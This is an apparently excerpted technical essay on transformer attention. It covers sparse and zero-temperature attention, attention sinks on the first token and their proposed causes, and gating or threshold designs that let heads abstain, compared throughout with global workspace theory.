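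Sparsemax has a milder form of the problem. Its weights change continuously, and candidates with nonzero weight receive gradients. An excluded candidate receives none, so if the head needed "because" but excluded it, training on that query would not directly raise its score. In practice this hasn't prevented learning. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) used entmax in every attention head of translation models and found translation quality at least as good as with softmax on four datasets. In one version, training also set $\alpha$ separately for each head.

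Ram and colleagues found that top-k attention, which uses a hard cut-off, often learned structured languages much faster than full attention and generalized at least as well. Sparse patterns fixed in advance, such as a window of nearby positions, showed no such benefit. Top-k avoids the worst of the gradient problem because the positions it keeps still share their weight through softmax. Those positions also have similar scores, and the smaller spread makes the softmax less sensitive to changes in its input.

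One could instead train with softmax and set the temperature to zero afterwards. This works only if the right candidate has the highest score. Suppose that "road" scored 2.1 and "chicken", the right noun, scored 2. With softmax, the output would be 49% "road" and 45% "chicken", and later layers might still recover "chicken". At zero temperature, the output would contain only "road". Veličković and colleagues argue that this danger is greatest in the sharpest heads, because a head needs large weights to be sharp. Large weights encourage overfitting, which makes the wrong item more likely to get the top score on unfamiliar inputs.

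### Attention at zero temperature

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) distinguishes three ways soft attention fails on large inputs. Setting the temperature to zero fixes only the first.

- **Dispersion.** Mohsenvand set a layer's weights by hand to play SET, a card game in which the player looks for cards that complete a set. A temperature tuned for 8 cards on the table began to give wrong answers at 48. At zero temperature the same layer was right at every size.
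- **Resolution.** Learned scores contain errors too small to matter in training. When a softmax network learned to find the highest-priority item in sets of at most 16, it also gave each class of item its own small bonus or penalty. These offsets spanned 2 to 6 thousandths of the priority range. Among 4,096 items, that is roughly 8 to 25 times the average gap between neighbors, so the class often decided the winner.
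- **Carried error.** A network that runs the same layer in a loop passes small errors from one round to the next. In a search through a graph, the right answer's margin was about 15 at the depths seen in training and fell below zero in some deeper parts. An ordinary transformer applies each layer once, so this failure concerns it less directly.

The second failure indicates how risky it is to cool a trained network. On sets of 4,096 items, Mohsenvand's softmax networks were right 17.6% of the time as trained and 36.3% at zero temperature. Cooling therefore helped overall, contrary to what the overfitting argument suggests, but the wrong item had the top score in most sets. The networks did somewhat worse than those Veličković and colleagues trained for the same task, so the figures are better evidence of what causes the errors than of how well softmax can perform.

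Mohsenvand's own design, the cold layer, replaces the contest between scores with exact comparisons and counts. To find the highest-priority item, it counts how many rivals outrank each item and picks the item with the lowest count. These comparisons are hard yes-or-no tests, which provide no gradient to learn from, so during training the layer uses the slope of a smooth curve as the gradient. After training on sets of at most 16 items, it was right on at least 99.95% of sets at every size up to 16,384, in each of ten training runs. All its errors were on sets whose top two priorities were equal at the computer's precision.

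A network that made the same comparisons but used a soft count was right on 42% of sets of 4,096 items. It was right on at least 99.96% when its count was made hard and its weights were left unchanged. This is a cleaner test than comparing two differently trained networks, because the learned comparisons were the same both times. The soft count included rivals at slightly different rates depending on their class, by 1 to 3 thousandths. Over 4,096 items, that adds up to about 5 to 11 rivals, while the counts for the best item and the runner-up should differ by one.

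But the layer differs from an attention head in more than temperature. For this task it receives the exact result of comparing every two priorities, so it never has to learn a score that ranks them. In its general form it keeps a vector for every pair of items, and its computation grows with the cube of the number of items, which would be prohibitive for a long text. The paper is also a recent preprint by a single author, who states that AI systems produced the code, the proofs and drafts of the text. It is good evidence that a network can learn to use hard selection and stay accurate at a thousand times its training size, but little evidence about whether heads in a language model could do the same.

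Another of Mohsenvand's experiments shows that hard decisions can reduce accuracy when the evidence is noisy. A language model extracted family relations from short stories, and the cold layer used them to infer how two people were related. The extracted relations often included ones that weren't in the story. When the layer treated each relation as simply true or false, it answered 34.6% of the questions correctly, because nothing could outweigh a false one. When it kept the model's confidence in each relation and chose the best-supported chain, it answered 56.5% correctly. The second version still picks a single winner, but it keeps the evidence graded until the final choice.

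### Cost or sharpness

Designers of sparse attention have mostly wanted to save computation. In full attention, every position is scored against every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Ram and colleagues observe that the literature has treated sparse attention as an approximation of full attention, which makes the zeros a loss to minimize. Entmax, by contrast, is designed to produce zeros for their own sake, even though this slows training. The models in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* trained at 90% of the speed of softmax with $\alpha$ fixed at 1.5, and at 75% with $\alpha$ learned.

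The motive for sparsity affects whether positions compete. A head that computes every score before keeping the top $k$ lets every position compete, but it also does much of the computation that sparsity was supposed to avoid. Methods that save more computation rule positions out beforehand. Some admit only a window of nearby positions, or a few designated positions that every query can read. Others sort tokens into groups by clustering or hashing and let each query read only its own group. A position outside the window or group gets zero weight without having competed. In a global workspace, a content stays out because others beat it, so this kind of exclusion is a poor match even though it is just as complete.

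Top-k selection over computed scores is the closer match. It can also reduce crowding, as it did when Gollapudi and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring documents, but it can't help a document that scores too low to be kept.

### Excluded from one read

Vasylenko and colleagues describe an attention layer as a graph, with a link from each position to every position it reads. Softmax keeps all the links and varies their strength, whereas entmax removes some. If one head's query at "it" gives "road" a weight of zero, that head's link to "road" disappears, but another head at "it" can still read "road".

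The content of "road" can also reach "it" indirectly, if a head at "because" reads "road" in one layer and a head at "it" reads "because" in the next. If every position reads at most $s$ others in each of $L$ layers, up to $s^L$ routes can lead into the final vector. With $s = 10$ and $L = 4$, that is 10,000 routes, so a lot can still get through. Vasylenko and colleagues count these routes to show that sparse attention has far fewer of them than the $n^L$ of full attention, which should help gradients reach distant tokens.

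Ram and colleagues quote a proposal by Bengio that connects input-dependent sparse attention with global workspace theory. In it, an attention mechanism selects the elements of a conscious thought, which the brain then broadcasts to influence perception, action and the next thought. Sparsemax, entmax and top-k can make a real selection, in which the elements left out contribute nothing to the result. But the result goes to a single position, and the selection applies only to the head that made it. Keeping "road" from affecting the prediction at "it" would require blocking every path between them, and each head's zeros depend on its own scores.

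## Attention sinks and the explanations for them

An attention head must distribute all of its weight even when no available token matches the query. In trained language models, much of this weight goes to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, called such a position an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, trace the observation back to 2019, when other researchers called it "null attention" or a "no-op".

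Attention sinks complicate the comparison with a global workspace. If the position with the largest weight counts as the winner, the winner in a language model is usually a token that has little to do with the rest of the text.

### Deleting the first four tokens

Xiao and colleagues wanted language models to handle texts of unlimited length. A model that generates text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so it needs more memory as the text grows. An obvious way to limit this is to keep only the most recent keys and values. When they kept only those of the latest 1,024 tokens while running Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens, the model's perplexity rose to 5,158. Keeping those of the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 brought it down to 5.40.

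Perplexity was still only 5.60 when line breaks replaced the four tokens, so their meaning hardly mattered. The model didn't need the opening of the book either, since it also predicted well when the researchers recomputed everything from the recent tokens alone, which put a different token first.

The softmax denominator explains the collapse. In an invented example, the query at "it" gives the first token a score of 6, and gives "chicken", "road" and "because" scores of 2, 1.5 and 0. The first token gets a weight of 0.969 and "chicken" gets 0.018. Without the first token, the weight of "chicken" rises to 0.574, 32 times as much. A head that was adding almost nothing from these words now adds a large blend of them, and later layers receive input unlike anything in training.

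Models differ in how much they depend on the first tokens. Deleting them raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 9.6 to 3,360, but Falcon-7B's only from 12.1 to 17.9.

### How common sinks are

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measure sinks by averaging the weight that all $T$ positions in a text give to the first one:

$$\bar{\alpha}_1 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \alpha_{i1}$$

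They count a head as having a sink if this average is above 0.3. If every position in a text of 64 tokens spread its weight evenly, the average would be 0.07. The table gives the percentage of heads with a sink.

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0.0 |

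Gu and colleagues found sinks even in a model with 14 million parameters, and further training for chat made little difference. The percentages depend on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, Barbero and colleagues found sinks in 46% of the heads of Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B version and 78% in the 405B version. At least 63% of all the attention weight in the 405B version therefore went to the first token.

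Rizwan and colleagues cite a measurement by Qiu and colleagues in a model with 15 billion parameters. The first token received 46.7% of the attention weight on average and 83% in one layer. Some newer models include gates that reduce this share.

A sink is also a candidate in the softmax, so dispersion affects it too. To hold a weight of 0.8 at temperature 1, it needs a score 8.3 higher than those of 1,000 equal rivals, or 15.2 higher than those of a million. Gu and colleagues did find that fewer heads passed their threshold as texts got longer.

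*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang et al., 2026) surveys more than 200 studies and reports sinks in many kinds of transformer. In BERT they form on markers that separate or label sentences, and in image models on patches of background. Language models with a causal mask also have sinks on punctuation and on words with little meaning. Su and colleagues point out that a token is a sink only if its attention weight is both large and out of proportion to the token's information.

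### Massive activations and small values

In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that from the second layer on, the first token, which acts as the sink, has a far longer residual stream vector than other tokens. A few of the vector's entries, called massive activations, are extremely large. Yet the key and value computed from this vector are much shorter than those of other tokens.

This is possible because the model rescales every vector to a standard size before computing queries, keys and values. This removes the vector's length but preserves its direction, which the few huge entries determine. A short key can still get a high score, because a dot product depends on the angle between two vectors as well as their lengths, and the first token's key is much more closely aligned with the queries than other keys are. Gu and colleagues therefore compare this key to a bias, a fixed amount that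 raises the score regardless of the query.

The first token's short value vector limits what the head passes on. In the invented example, suppose the first token's value vector has length 0.1 and the others have length 1. With a weight of 0.969 on the first token, the head's weighted average is at most 0.13 long. Without the first token, it could be as long as 1.

Massive activations and sinks usually occur together, but one can shrink without the other. Rizwan and colleagues report that one gate that Qiu and colleagues tested reduced the massive activations but still left 30.1% of the attention on the first token.

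### A default for heads with nothing to read

Xiao and colleagues attributed sinks to the requirement that the weights add up to one. When a head has no good match, the weight still has to go somewhere, and putting it on a token with a small value changes the output little. If the value is close to zero, the sink's term in the denominator works much like the constant $\sigma$ in divisive normalization, which keeps responses small when every drive is weak.

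Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that fits this explanation closely. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the marker that opens the text. The apostrophe's value vector is the longest of those they plotted, and the marker's is the shortest. The head therefore changes the residual stream considerably when it attends to the apostrophe and hardly at all when it attends to the marker.

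Guo and colleagues (2024) found a head in Llama 2-7B that attends to many positions in computer code but puts its weight on the first token in Wikipedia text.

Gu and colleagues tested the role of normalization by training models with sigmoid attention, which converts each score to a weight separately, so a head can give little weight to every token. No sinks formed in models of up to 1 billion parameters. This is good evidence that normalization contributes to sinks, but it doesn't show that every sink marks an idle head.

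### A proof that some tasks require a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) turned this explanation into a theorem about a simple task. Each sequence begins with a marker that has no content. Every other token has random content, and one of them also carries a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the marker. At every other position, it must output zero.

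The theorem covers a single attention layer with one head. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level such that every model with a worst-case error below it satisfies

$$\alpha_{i1} \ge 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{at every position } i \text{ except the trigger}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. In other words, a model that does the task well enough must put nearly all its weight on the marker whenever it has nothing to report.

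The proof starts by assuming that the head instead gives substantial weight to ordinary tokens at some position where the output must be zero. Their contributions can't reliably cancel, because the model must also output zero on shorter sequences, which contain fewer tokens. The head must therefore map the contents of these tokens to values close to zero. But it uses the same value matrix at the trigger, where it has to output the average of those contents. Two sequences that differ in one ordinary token would then get almost the same output although their correct averages differ, which contradicts the assumption that the error is small. The marker avoids this conflict because the model never has to output its content.

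Ran-Milo also constructed a head that does the task perfectly with no weight on the marker. It uses ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with zero and doesn't force the weights to add up to one. When he trained small models on sequences of 16 tokens, the softmax versions developed sinks and the ReLU versions didn't.

For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position other than the trigger. It also assumes one head per layer and no feedforward blocks. With two heads, one could write the average at every position and the other could write its negative at the ordinary positions, so their outputs would cancel there without a sink. In Ran-Milo's experiments, models with several heads still developed sinks during training, though not in every head.

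The theorem also assumes that the head's output must be almost exactly zero, which is stricter than anything in ordinary language modeling, where later layers can correct a small unwanted output. It proves that softmax can force a sink when a head must output almost nothing until a trigger appears. Experiments are still needed to determine how many of the sinks in a large model arise for this reason.

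### A brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks keep the vectors at different positions from becoming too similar. Each attention layer mixes information across positions, and repeated mixing can erase the differences between the vectors. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares this to stirring dabs of paint until they become a single color. A head mixes little information when it gives most of its weight to a token with a small value vector.

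Barbero and colleagues derive a limit on how much a change in one token can affect another token's final vector. The limit is a sum over all the routes between the two tokens through the layers, and each route contributes the product of its attention weights. If a sink takes 0.9 of the weight at every step, no other position can have more than 0.1, and a route with two attention steps between ordinary tokens contributes at most 0.01.

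To test this in Gemma 7B, they changed a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through the model. When they removed the opening marker, the change spread much further and the attention patterns became smoother.

But removing the marker may also impair the model more generally. Barbero and colleagues trained small models that always had the marker in first place, and removing it afterwards raised the loss, the average prediction error, from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma depends on its marker in a similar way, the wider spread could partly reflect a model that no longer works properly.

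Their training experiments avoid this problem. The models had about 120 million parameters and were trained on the same amount of text, but with different context lengths. They reached similar losses, but sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and became much more common as the context grew. We would expect this if longer contexts cause more mixing. But a longer context may also contain more text that is irrelevant to a given head, so the explanation that heads need a default also predicts this trend.

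The higher sink rates in larger Llama models are similarly ambiguous, since those models have both more layers and more heads that could specialize. Among the model families Gu and colleagues compared, only Pythia showed clearly stronger sinks at larger sizes.

The two explanations are compatible, since a head that writes almost nothing also mixes almost nothing. They differ over whether the sink is useful because the individual head has nothing relevant to read or because the sink helps keep the whole stack of layers stable.

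### Why the first token

Neither purpose requires the sink to be at the beginning. Xiao and colleagues attribute the location to the causal mask. Every later position can read the first token, but only a few can read a token near the end, so training has more opportunities to turn the first token into a sink.

The mask also keeps the first token's vector independent of later tokens, so the model can easily give that token a distinctive key. When Gu and colleagues removed the mask within an opening passage, they found that sinks could form on other tokens in that passage.

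The texts made of one repeated token provide further evidence, because sinks disappeared on them in Mistral and the LLaMA models but remained in GPT2-XL, which adds a different learned vector at each position. In a model without separate vectors for absolute positions, every position in such a text computes the same thing, because an average of identical values is the same value. All the tokens then have the massive activations that normally mark the first one, and they share the attention weight.

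The opening marker helps attention sinks form but isn't necessary. In Barbero and colleagues' small models, 65% of heads had a sink on the first token when training did not fix a marker there, compared with 91% when the marker was always there.

Causal masking can explain the location of a sink in these models, but not why sinks exist. BERT develops them without a causal mask.

### How training builds a sink

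Sinks are absent at the start of training. Gu and colleagues trained a model of about 60 million parameters for 20,000 steps, and sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Smaller learning rates delayed and weakened them. With too little training data, the model overfitted and no sinks formed. Weight decay pulls parameters towards zero during training. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the share of heads with a sink from 18% to 41%, but very high settings damaged the model and removed the sinks.

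The training objective also affects the sink. Rizwan and colleagues report that changing only a model's objective removed almost all of its sink. This is consistent with Ran-Milo's theorem, which applies to models that have learned a particular task. However, Rizwan and colleagues' models had only about a million parameters, and gating didn't reduce the sink in them as it had in larger models.

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, identified a circuit behind the finished sink in the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. GPT-2 adds a constant vector $b$, the query bias, to every query in a head. Leaving out the scaling, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is then

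$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i) \cdot k_j + b \cdot k_j$$

where $x_i$ is the vector at position $i$ and $W_Q$ is the query matrix. The second term doesn't depend on $i$, so all queries give position $j$ the same bonus. The first position gets an especially large one. The feedforward part of the first layer turns that position's code into a vector with massive activations, and the key matrices carry those entries into a key that lines up with the query bias.

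Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the circuit on 300 texts of 40 tokens each. They measured the average attention weight from the second half of each text to the first position.

| Change to the model | Weight on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Query bias set to zero | 0.251 |
| First position given the second position's code | 0.017 |
| Processed position signals of the first two positions swapped | 0.035 |
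| Raw position codes swapped at the same point | 0.557 |
| First token's word vector set to zero | 0.561 |
| All feedforward parts skipped | 0.283 |
| Three key-matrix columns that read massive activations set to zero | 0.367 |
| Three random key-matrix columns set to zero | 0.563 |

The sink depends on the processed position signal and very little on the word. These interventions change one component at a time and include controls, so they support a causal claim for GPT-2. But nearly half the sink remained without the query bias, so the bias isn't the only source of the high score.

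The circuit doesn't generalize to all transformers. Many models develop strong sinks without a query bias, and Ran-Milo and colleagues note that the same is true of each component they identified. Training can evidently produce the same pattern through different circuits. This makes it more plausible that sinks are useful, but the circuit doesn't show whether they are useful as a default, as a limit on mixing or as both.

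### Sinks that carry information

A sink can be more than a place to put unneeded weight, because its content can matter. In a causal model, a fixed opening marker carries no information about the rest of the text because it can't attend to later positions. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) changed this in trained models by letting the marker attend to every position at one layer while the model processed the prompt. Later tokens could then get a summary of the prompt from a position to which they already gave a lot of weight.

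With the change, four models that handle both images and text were 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points more accurate, on average across four benchmarks, than with the same step-by-step prompting without it. These gains are about as large as the standard deviations that Zhu and colleagues report. The marker also received less attention, and words in the prompt received more.

The experiment suggests that later tokens can get usable information from a sink. Zhu and colleagues put that information there themselves, so the result isn't evidence that unmodified markers carry any. The fall in the marker's weight fits the idea that the sink is a default, because unneeded weight could do more harm on a position full of content. A simpler explanation could be that changing the marker's vector changes its key.

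Unlike a sink at the start of a text, a later one may hold information about what came before it. A full stop, for example, can attend to the sentence it ends. Zhu and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that some sinks carry information about the whole input and affect what the model generates. Rizwan and colleagues describe a related proposal in which a model stores information at the sink and retrieves it later. A large weight on such a sink could mean that the model is retrieving information from it. The explanation by unneeded weight would then cover many sinks but not all of them.

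### Sinks without softmax

Mamba is a type of language model that reads a text in order and updates a fixed-size state, without queries, keys or softmax. Its output at each position can still be written as a weighted sum of the inputs so far. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues, 2026) computed these weights for Falcon-Mamba-7B and found that they concentrated on the first token, more strongly in deeper layers.

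If this is the same phenomenon, softmax normalization can't be the only cause of sinks. Ran-Milo's theorem would still hold, because it shows only that softmax models need a sink for certain tasks, not that other models never develop one. But the result would be evidence against treating every sink as a place for weight that the head had to assign somewhere.

Nguyen and colleagues adapted the measure of Gu and colleagues to Mamba, with the same threshold of 0.3, and applied it to 200 of the 4,096 channels in each layer. But the weights in Mamba are not shares of a fixed total. They can be negative, and one can grow without reducing the others. A high value therefore doesn't mean, as it would in an attention head, that the first token has taken weight from other tokens.

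Under simplifying assumptions, such as the same step size in every channel, their theory predicts that the vectors of later tokens move towards the first token's direction or its opposite. This makes the tokens more alike, whereas Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks in transformers keep them apart. Whether sinks appear in Mamba-based models is also disputed, since Ran-Milo cites earlier work for the claim that they don't.

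### Winning by default

In GPT-2, part of the first token's score is a bonus that it gets from every query. So although the first token gets most of the weight, its lead over "chicken" doesn't measure how much better it matches the query at "it".

In a global workspace, the winner's content becomes available to the other processes. When a sink with a small value wins, the head passes on very little. The head in Gemma 7B can give a large weight to the opening marker in one place and to an apostrophe in another, but it has selected something only in the second case. To tell the two cases apart, we need the lengths of the values as well as the weights.

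Ignoring the sink doesn't correct for this. In the example with a first-token score of 6, removing the first token and rescaling the other weights would bring the weight on "chicken" back to 0.574. The head would then appear to have selected "chicken", even though it had put less than 2% of its weight there.

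## Whether an attention head can select nothing

Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores. If five words all have the same score for a query, each gets a weight of 0.2, whether that score is 5 or −5. Sparsemax can give zero weight to words that score far enough below the highest, but its weights also sum to one, so it can't give zero to all five.

*Screening Is Enough* (Nakanishi, 2026) defines a standard of relevance as absolute if its values lie on a fixed bounded scale, do not depend on competing keys or the length of the text, need no adjustment for length, and can all be zero. A head with such a standard could compare its query with every word and, if none matched, read nothing.

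In *Attention Is Off By One*, Miller (2023) argues that softmax suits a language model's last step, which has to produce a token, but not its attention heads, whose outputs are optional additions to the residual stream. He expects the mismatch to be worse for specialized heads because they more often have nothing to add.

### How a sink sets a threshold

Trained heads abstain anyway, by putting most of their weight on a sink whose value is close to zero. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show that this works as a gate. Let $s_0$ be the sink's score and $\alpha_0$ its weight. The sink contributes almost nothing, so the head's output is approximately

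$$(1-\alpha_0)\sum_{j\neq 0}\tilde\alpha_j\,v_j, \qquad \tilde\alpha_j=\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_0}$$

The weights $\tilde\alpha_j$ are the ones softmax would give the real tokens if the sink weren't there. The sink therefore leaves the mixture as it is and shrinks it by the factor $g = 1-\alpha_0$. Writing out the softmax gives

$$g=\frac{\sum_{j\neq 0}e^{s_j}}{e^{s_0}+\sum_{j\neq 0}e^{s_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(L-s_0)}}=\mathrm{sigmoid}(L-s_0), \qquad L=\ln\sum_{j\neq 0}e^{s_j}$$

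$L$ is the log-sum-exp of the real scores. When one score is far ahead of the rest, $L$ is only slightly above it.

Suppose the sink scores 6 and three real words score 1, 0 and 0. Then $L$ is 1.55 and the gate is about 0.01, so the head adds about 1% of the mixture it would have added without a sink. If the first word's score rises to 9, $L$ is just over 9 and the gate is about 0.95. The gate is 0.5 when $L$ equals the sink's score, so that score acts as a threshold. With an ordinary sink on the first token, the threshold varies between queries, because each query has its own dot product with the first token's key.

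The approximation seems good in practice. When Fu and colleagues set the first token's value to exactly zero in models with standard attention, performance barely dropped.

But the gate responds to the real tokens' pooled scores, so many weak matches together can open it. With a threshold of 6, a single word with a score of 0 opens the gate to 0.002, while a thousand such words open it to 0.71. Unless the sink's score rises with the length of the text, a head that abstains on a short text may stop abstaining on a long one. It then adds an average of a thousand irrelevant values. That average may be small if the values point in different directions, but the gate opens whether or not they do.

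### A term in the denominator

Miller's remedy is to add one to the softmax denominator:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Adding 1 to softmax's denominator is equivalent to adding an extra candidate with a score of 0 and a value of zero. It also makes softmax a case of divisive normalization with the constant $\sigma$ set to 1. The total weight on the real words can then vary, while the ratios between their weights stay the same. For example, five words scoring 5 get a total weight of 0.999, while five words scoring −5 get 0.03.

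Miller presented this as an opinion piece and ran no experiments. He wanted to make language models easier to compress, and he predicted that the change would do this by removing extreme activations.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open models with a similar design, in which the phantom's score is in effect a constant $b$ learned separately for each head. The gate becomes $\mathrm{sigmoid}(L-b)$. OpenAI states that this lets a head attend to no tokens, but doesn't compare the models with versions that lack the learned constant.

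Others have made that comparison in smaller models. In *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, Wang (2026) trained matched models with three random seeds each. The learned sink score lowered the loss by 0.0185 at 10 million parameters, 0.0052 at 124 million and 0.0103 at 350 million. The last figure has a standard error of 0.0084, so it could easily be noise. The average weight on the phantom grew with model size, which suggests that larger models use the option more, even if the benefit is hard to measure. Fu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters, and the learned sink raised the average score over ten benchmarks by 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points.

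If a head needs only a harmless place to put its unused weight, an extra key with no value attached should replace the first token as the sink. Gu and colleagues found this when they trained models with such a key. The sink moved from the first token to the extra key, and performance was about the same. When they gave the extra key a fixed value vector and increased that vector's length, the weight moved back to the first token. So the position that takes the unused weight has to contribute very little to the head's output.

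Learned sink scores replace the first-token sink less completely in some large models. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) still finds sinks on the first token in gpt-oss, mainly in the middle layers. It suggests that the first token also supplies a constant vector that heads add to their output, which a learned sink can't do because it has no value vector. Fu and colleagues report that the first token can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, which also has learned sink scores. A head in such a model can put unused weight on the first token or the learned sink, so an estimate of its gate has to count both.

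### Weights without a shared total

Sigmoid attention has no shared denominator, so the weights can all be close to zero or all be close to one. The table gives the total weight on five words with equal scores.

| Method | All five score −5 | All five score 5 | Does one word's gain lower the others' weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Softmax with 1 in the denominator | 0.03 | 0.999 | yes |
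| Softmax with a learned sink score of 6 | 0.0001 | 0.65 | yes |
| Sigmoid | 0.03 | 4.97 | no |

The total weight in sigmoid attention has no fixed limit. If a thousand words all score 0, each gets a weight of 0.5 and the total is 500. This may explain a difficulty in training: *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (2024) identifies large attention outputs early in training as the main obstacle. With these outputs under control, sigmoid attention matched softmax on language, vision and speech tasks, so competition between positions is apparently not essential to a transformer's performance on those tasks. An optimized implementation also ran 17% faster than a comparable one for softmax.

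Nakanishi's own method, screening, makes the threshold explicit. It scales every query and key to length 1, so that their dot product $s$ lies between −1 and 1, and computes the relevance of each position as

$$\left[\max\left(1-\frac{1-s}{r},\ 0\right)\right]^2$$

where $r$ is a learned width. With $r$ at 0.5, a similarity of 0.8 gives a relevance of 0.36, and any similarity of 0.5 or less gives exactly zero. The threshold applies to each position separately, so a thousand weak matches contribute nothing, whereas they could open the gate of a head with a sink.

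Screening accepts each position independently of the others, but there is still some competition over how much each accepted position contributes. Screening adds up the accepted values and then compresses the sum so that its length stays below 1. A single value with a relevance of 1 contributes 0.76 of its length. If the head accepts a second such value at right angles to the first, each contributes 0.63.

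Nakanishi compared 12 attention mechanisms, including softmax with one added to the denominator, entmax and sigmoid attention, in a transformer of 353 million parameters trained on texts of 4,096 tokens. Only screening kept both low perplexity and reliable retrieval on longer texts. This favors judging each position against an absolute standard, but the comparison used one trained model per mechanism, and Nakanishi designed screening. Besides having a threshold, screening differs from the other mechanisms in how it limits distance and output size.

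### Scaling the result of softmax

Two further designs keep the softmax and modify what comes out of it. Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Scaled Attention*, object that a learned sink score is the same for every input and leaves the division among real tokens largely unchanged. The first half of this is true of the threshold but not of the gate, which depends on the real scores through $L$. Their alternative turns each softmax weight $p_i$ into

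$$w_i = a\,p_i+\frac{\bar a-a}{N}$$

Here the model computes $a$ from the vector at the query's position, $\bar a$ is a running average of $a$ from training, and $N$ is the number of keys.

The second term limits how far a head can abstain. Its sum over $N$ positions is $\bar a-a$, so the weights for a query that can read all $N$ positions total $\bar a$, whatever the query's own $a$ is. For example, with $\bar a=1$ and $a=0.2$, softmax weights of 0.574, 0.348 and 0.078 become 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28, which are flatter but have the same total. Bae and colleagues report totals that vary widely between queries. Given their formula, this variation presumably comes from queries that can't read all $N$ positions because of the causal mask.

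The words still compete through $p_i$. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the first token received less weight than with softmax or a learned sink. Bae and colleagues also report more stable training and better task performance. These results support adjusting the sharpness of attention for each query, but they aren't good evidence about whether a head can select nothing.

Gated attention scales the head's whole output. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply it by a sigmoid computed from the vector at the query's position. They tested variants in a model with 15 billion parameters:

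| Gate | Weight on the first token | Average gate value | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | – | 6.026 |
| Separate for each head and each entry of its output | 4.8% | 0.12 | 5.761 |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 0.17 | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads in a layer | 30.1% | 0.27 | 5.801 |
| On the values, before they are averaged | 29.7% | 0.22 | 5.820 |
| Learned, but the same for every input | 36.4% | 0.34 | 5.917 |
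| Separate, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 0.65 | 5.900 |

The attention sink on the first token nearly disappears only when the gate can close one head for one query. If the gate can't close, or can't close heads individually, much of the weight stays on that token. This is strong evidence that a large part of the sink's function was to let heads abstain, though Rizwan and colleagues saw no such effect in their far smaller models.

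The lower perplexity is harder to interpret, since even a gate that is the same for every input produced some of the improvement. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the nonlinear step that a gate adds between the value and output matrices. Wang separates abstention from noise filtering, in which a gate on the values suppresses a value because of its content, whichever query reads it. Adding such a filter to a learned sink score improved the loss by at most 0.004 at 10 million parameters and by about 0.009 at 350 million, where the sink score itself had improved it by roughly as much. A gain from gating therefore doesn't by itself show how much a model needed to abstain.

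Sinks also did little visible harm at ordinary lengths. On a test of long-context skills at 32,000 tokens, the model with gates scored 79.8 and the one without scored 79.5. A large difference appeared only after Qiu and colleagues extended both models' context windows to 128,000 tokens, where the model with gates scored 58.8 and the one without scored 31.7.

The softmax inside the gated head is unchanged. Its weights still add up to one, and the words still compete for them, even when the gate then discards nearly all of the result.

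### Access threshold or volume control

A threshold for workspace access has to be partly absolute, because a stimulus can be too faint to notice even when nothing competes with it. Softmax with a sink combines a relative standard with an absolute one, since real tokens compete with each other for shares and together have to exceed the sink's score. Sigmoid attention and screening have only the absolute standard and let in every candidate that meets it, which doesn't suit a workspace with limited capacity.

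The sink's gate opens gradually, taking a rise of 4.4 in $L$ to go from 10% to 90% open. Ignition is self-amplifying and would push a partly open gate further open, but nothing does this for the sink's gate. The missing amplification matters more than the gradual slope, because a head can make the gate arbitrarily steep by scaling up all its scores, but this only sharpens the response to the same input.

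The problem with gated attention is that its gate depends only on the vector at the query's position, so even a perfect match between "chicken" and the query at "it" doesn't affect whether the gate opens. Earlier layers may have added relevant information to that vector, but the gate still doesn't depend on the match the head has just computed. "Volume control" is a good description of this gate. A sink's gate responds to the match, so it also acts as a threshold.

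Neither kind of gate controls more than one read, so if one head at "it" reads nothing, another can still read "chicken" in full. Fu and colleagues compare the heads of a layer to the experts in a mixture-of-experts layer, with the gates as the router. An ordinary router makes experts compete. For example, the one in the larger gpt-oss model picks 4 of 128 for each token. But opening the gate on one attention head doesn't limit the others, so all the heads in a layer can be open at once, or none.

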